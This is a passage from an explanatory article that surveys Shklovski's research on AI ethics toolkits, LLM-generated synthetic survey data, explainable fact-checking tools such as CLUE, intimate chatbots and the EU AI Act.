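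For that reason, their claim that moral stress is "always part of the deal" seems too strong. They also suggest that this stress can explain why so many ethics efforts fail, but the team they observed did not give up. A better test would measure stress in several teams before and after training, and then see which stopped using the toolkit. Nursing researchers already have a scale for moral distress that someone could adapt.

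Other research supports parts of the account. Rattay and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, who found self-doubt and suffering among designers who lacked the power to change unfair business models. Widder and Nafus argued in 2023 that dividing software work into modules makes it hard to say who is responsible for what. These studies make it unlikely that the city's team was an exception, but they do not show that ethics toolkits cause the distress.

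Rattay and colleagues recommend holding sessions where teams can talk about how the work affects them, and reassuring them that discomfort does not mean they have failed. This would probably have helped Nadine. They also warn that emotional support is not enough if employees lack the power to change anything. In the pavement case, the team could worry less if someone with authority decided what the city may use the model for.

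## Research on synthetic data, language models and AI regulation

Shklovski's other recent work deals with the data that go into AI systems and with how people use their output. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some social scientists now ask language models the questions they would otherwise put to people. A researcher might tell a model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, record its answer to a survey question, and repeat this with a thousand other descriptions. At least 60 papers on such synthetic respondents appeared between October 2022 and July 2024, according to the programme of a European survey research conference (ESRA, 2025).

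Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, reviewed this literature in an essay, without running an experiment of their own. They found researchers using models in three ways:

- Simulations: many copies of a model play different characters and interact, for example to see which design of a social media platform produces less abuse.
- Experiments: a model takes the place of the participant in a psychological or economic study.
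- Surveys and interviews: a model answers the questions, and the researchers analyse its answers as data. Rossi and colleagues consider this the least common use and the most problematic.

Synthetic data are much older than language models. A statistics office may model a confidential census, generate artificial records and compare them with the originals. Data generated by a language model cannot be checked this way, because its developers did not build it to reproduce any particular dataset and mostly do not disclose what text they used. Rossi and colleagues accept that every model of society is wrong in some way, but they object that researchers cannot tell how a language model is wrong.

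One common check is whether a model reproduces a famous experiment. Aher and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. The model "complied" about as often as Milgram's participants had. Its training text probably included descriptions of the experiment, so Aher and colleagues also altered the scenario. Rossi and colleagues further object that other researchers have repeatedly questioned whether Milgram's results show how people in general behave, so the model may have reproduced a well-known story about human nature. The check would also penalise a model that predicted something true but new.

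Supporters of the method, such as Argyle and colleagues, argue that bias in the training text is useful. If the text contains the attitudes of many groups, the right prompt should bring out those of any one group. Rossi and colleagues call this assumption "segmentability" and doubt that it holds for small groups, about whom there may be little text. Companies also train their chatbots to be inoffensive, which removes some of the bias that the method needs.

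### Right totals, wrong people

In 2025 Shklovski, Harrison, Hannah Devinney and Vagrant Gautam published a four-page paper, *Synthetic Data: Representation and/vs Representativeness*, for a workshop in Aarhus that they organised with Eddie Ungless. On the workshop's web page, Aarhus 2025 Conference's *Synthetic Data* (2025), "representativeness" refers to how many members of each group a dataset contains, and "representation" to the qualities the data assign to them.

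To see why the distinction matters, suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 use wheelchairs and 600 have jobs. Wheelchair users are as likely to work as anyone else, so 60 of them have jobs. A synthetic version of the town has the same totals, but only 10 of its wheelchair users have jobs. The synthetic data therefore show 90% of wheelchair users out of work instead of 40%. A hiring system trained on these data could reject qualified applicants.

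A careful statistician would catch this by checking the two characteristics together, but that gets harder as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, more than there are adults in the town, so many combinations would have no real person to compare with. Rossi and colleagues warn of "intersectional hallucination", a term they take from Johnson and Hajisharif for odd demographic combinations in synthetic data.

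Correcting the employment figures would not solve the problem of representation. If the dataset included interviews, every wheelchair user in it might talk about bravely overcoming adversity and never mention everyday matters such as the bus timetable. Counting people or jobs would not reveal this, so someone would have to read the interviews, preferably someone who knows the lives they are supposed to describe.

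### The case for synthetic data

Developers still have good reasons to want synthetic data. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts on responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. The developers used one model to produce data for training or testing another, including artificial medical records and legal documents when privacy rules prevented them from getting real ones. They also said they could not evaluate their systems at scale without synthetic data, since human testers cost too much.

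The same developers had trouble generating data that accurately depicted underrepresented groups, and they mostly checked quality by looking at a few examples. This supports Shklovski's concern about representation, although it hardly shows that the developers should stop using synthetic data. A team that cannot lawfully obtain patient records may have to choose between using imperfect synthetic records and having none.

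*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) similarly argues that simulations could complement real surveys in social science, because surveys are expensive, rarely reach a representative sample, and miss people who decline to answer. Rossi and colleagues argue, however, that missing data can be meaningful. A group may have refused to take part, or no researcher may have thought to ask, and artificial answers would hide both. They also cite Agnew and colleagues' argument that real participants have some power over a study because they can walk out or tell the researcher that a question rests on a misconception.

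To test how well language models imitate survey respondents, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its warmth towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, but its answers changed with small differences in wording, and even when the researchers repeated the same prompt at another time. Other studies in the essay's review found larger errors. Von der Heyde and colleagues built personas from German voting data and got inaccurate predictions of how people voted. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models and found that rewording a question did not shift their answers in the way it shifts people's.

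Most of the studies in the review used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so some of these errors may have disappeared. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) introduces a more demanding test. It compares 15 models with seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern, so a model that gets only the averages right should do poorly.

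Even with better models, researchers would still need such comparisons. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that researchers must collect human answers to know whether a simulation is any good. This limits the savings most on new questions, where a cheap substitute would be most attractive. Rossi and colleagues accept that models can help with prototypes and early hypotheses, where a wrong answer does little harm. For social scientists who want to do more than that, Rossi and colleagues suggest a model made for research, perhaps trained on text that people have deliberately donated.

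### A wider criticism of language models in research

Shklovski and Rossi returned to the subject with six other researchers in *Newer, Larger, Better?* (Balluff, Ho and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece that reports no new data. It criticises how scholars of political communication use language models to analyse texts, generate data and run experiments. Besides errors, the objections are that scholars who use a company's model depend on that company, often cannot see how the model works, and may have an unfair advantage over colleagues who cannot afford it. Computing also harms the environment. A summary of the same title on Fabio Giglietto's website describes the paper's practical advice as using the least resource-intensive method that can handle the task.

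This seems sensible for a small job, such as finding every speech that mentions a tax, but it is less clear that cheaper methods can do harder ones. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (AJPS, 2026) reports that language models can estimate parties' policy positions about as well as experts, in almost any language, for hundreds of dollars rather than the millions spent on earlier projects. On that evidence, refusing to use language models could itself widen the gap between rich and poor departments.

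The models' scores differed from the experts' on decentralisation because parties avoid stating unpopular positions in their manifestos. The AJPS paper treats this as a finding about party strategy, not a flaw. It can be both, since a researcher without the experts' scores would have had a wrong estimate. Still, anyone can check a model's score by rereading the manifesto, whereas a synthetic voter's answers have no real respondent who could explain them.

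### What fact-checkers want from automated tools

Checking is also the main theme of Shklovski's work on explainable AI with Greta Warren and Isabelle Augenstein, two computer scientists at Copenhagen. Researchers have built systems that label a claim true or false, but fact-checkers have been slow to trust them. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) held hour-long interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents in June and July 2024. They asked how the interviewees reach a verdict and what a tool would have to explain.

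Few participants cared how a tool picked out claims worth checking, because a poor suggestion did them little harm. They were much stricter about evidence and wanted court documents, official statistics or the original video, whereas automated systems tend to work from news articles and Wikipedia. Those working in languages other than English also found many tools unreliable, and a Nigerian journalist said that most could not understand African accents.

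The fact-checkers were strictest about verdicts. They publish their steps so that readers can repeat them, and they expected the same of a machine. A confidence score did not help much. One Polish participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted the tool to show the reason for doubt, such as that a key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. He said a percentage without a reason would make him more sceptical.

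Fact-checkers' requests are difficult to meet because a language model does not reach its verdict by the steps a journalist would take. Some participants would have accepted a simplified account that they could show their readers, but an American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the explanation. A reader can check whether the cited documents support a verdict without knowing how the model reached it, but someone deciding whether to trust the tool on the next claim needs to know what actually influenced the model.

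### Explaining a model's doubts

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried to build the kind of explanation that the Polish fact-checker wanted. Shklovski and Augenstein were co-authors. Their method, CLUE, starts with a claim and two or three pieces of evidence. The model gives a probability $p_i$ to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities:

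$$u = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an uncertainty of about 0.11. Probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% give about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then looks for the source of the doubt. It uses the model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly the model connects different words, to find related passages in the claim and the evidence. A language model labels each pair of passages as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The fact-checking model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its confidence. One version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards those passages while the model writes its explanation.

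To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input. If a word changed the model's uncertainty a lot, a faithful explanation should be more likely to mention it. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between a word's effect and whether it was mentioned was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13. With CLUE it was consistently higher but still weak, between about 0.01 and 0.10.

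The human evaluation offers limited support for CLUE. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each claim, one from ordinary prompting and two from versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but one would have done so about 67% of the time by chance, because two of the three were CLUE's. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73%. Sun and colleagues report that both versions ranked above ordinary prompting, although the raters often disagreed with one another. They acknowledge that the evaluation does not show whether professional fact-checkers would find the explanations useful.

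### Evidence or explanation

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing explanations with the evidence itself. The researchers gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict and its percentage certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw a CLUE explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents the system had used. The researchers varied whether the system was right and how certain it was.

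In an early trial, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question. Instead of asking whether the claim was true, they asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Even then, participants overwhelmingly rated the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. They used the evidence less when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed their names.

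This fits the interviews well, even though the participants were not professionals. But every participant could see the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much worse their decisions would have been without it. The convenience of the set-up probably mattered too. The authors cite an earlier study in which checking meant following links to outside sources, and people did so only 22–28% of the time. A designer who wants people to check an AI's answer should probably put the evidence next to it.

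### Intimate chatbots and medical data

Shklovski has also studied AI systems that imitate particular people. She co-supervised the doctoral thesis of Mirabelle Jones, an artist and computer scientist. In *The Data Is of Us but Not Us*, Jones (2024) used participatory art to explore how people relate to such systems. The projects involved performances with language models, deepfakes of participants' alternative selves, and personalised chatbots. Jones argues that feelings and bodily experience, which HCI research often leaves out, count as knowledge about AI.

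The chatbot project became *Artificial Intimacy* (2025), by Jones, Nastasia Griffioen, Christina Neumayer and Shklovski. The paper explores what counts as normal and personal by fine-tuning language models, which means training existing models further on a smaller set of texts. The thesis describes the personalised bot as a "mimic". A convincing imitation of someone's messages may therefore raise the same question as a synthetic survey respondent about how much of the person it captures.

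Shklovski has also written about real people's data, with Natalia-Rozalia Avlona. Linköping University lists their 2024 article as *Torquing patients into data*, with a subtitle about care "about, for and through medical data" in algorithmic systems. In science and technology studies, "torque" is Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's word for the twisting of a life to fit a classification. For instance, a patient whose illness falls between two diagnostic codes enters the dataset under one of them, and a system trained on that dataset learns the code but not that it fit the patient poorly.

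### The AI Act and digital constitutionalism

In her 2025–2026 fellowship project, "Digital Constitutionalism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", Shklovski examines the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to NetIAS, the project will create a framework for studying how AI and politics shape each other. She studies how fundamental rights and values change as they pass through new institutions, markets and technologies, with particular attention to technical standards. The NetIAS entry doesn't list a host institute or any results.

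The synthetic town suggests why standards deserve this attention. The Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", and a standards committee may have to turn that phrase into something a company can measure. If the committee counts only how many people belong to each group, the synthetic town passes. A right not to suffer discrimination would then have become, in practice, a right to appear in the data in the correct numbers. (This is an illustration, not a finding of the project.)

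Drawing on the fact-checking interviews, Shklovski, Warren and Augenstein warned that fully automated systems "may be easier to subvert as political winds shift" and called for tools that support fact-checkers instead of replacing them. They were also concerned that such systems could silence minority voices and weaken trust in the media. The fact-checking papers and the essay on synthetic data do not discuss catastrophic risk from AI, so they do not show her view on it.
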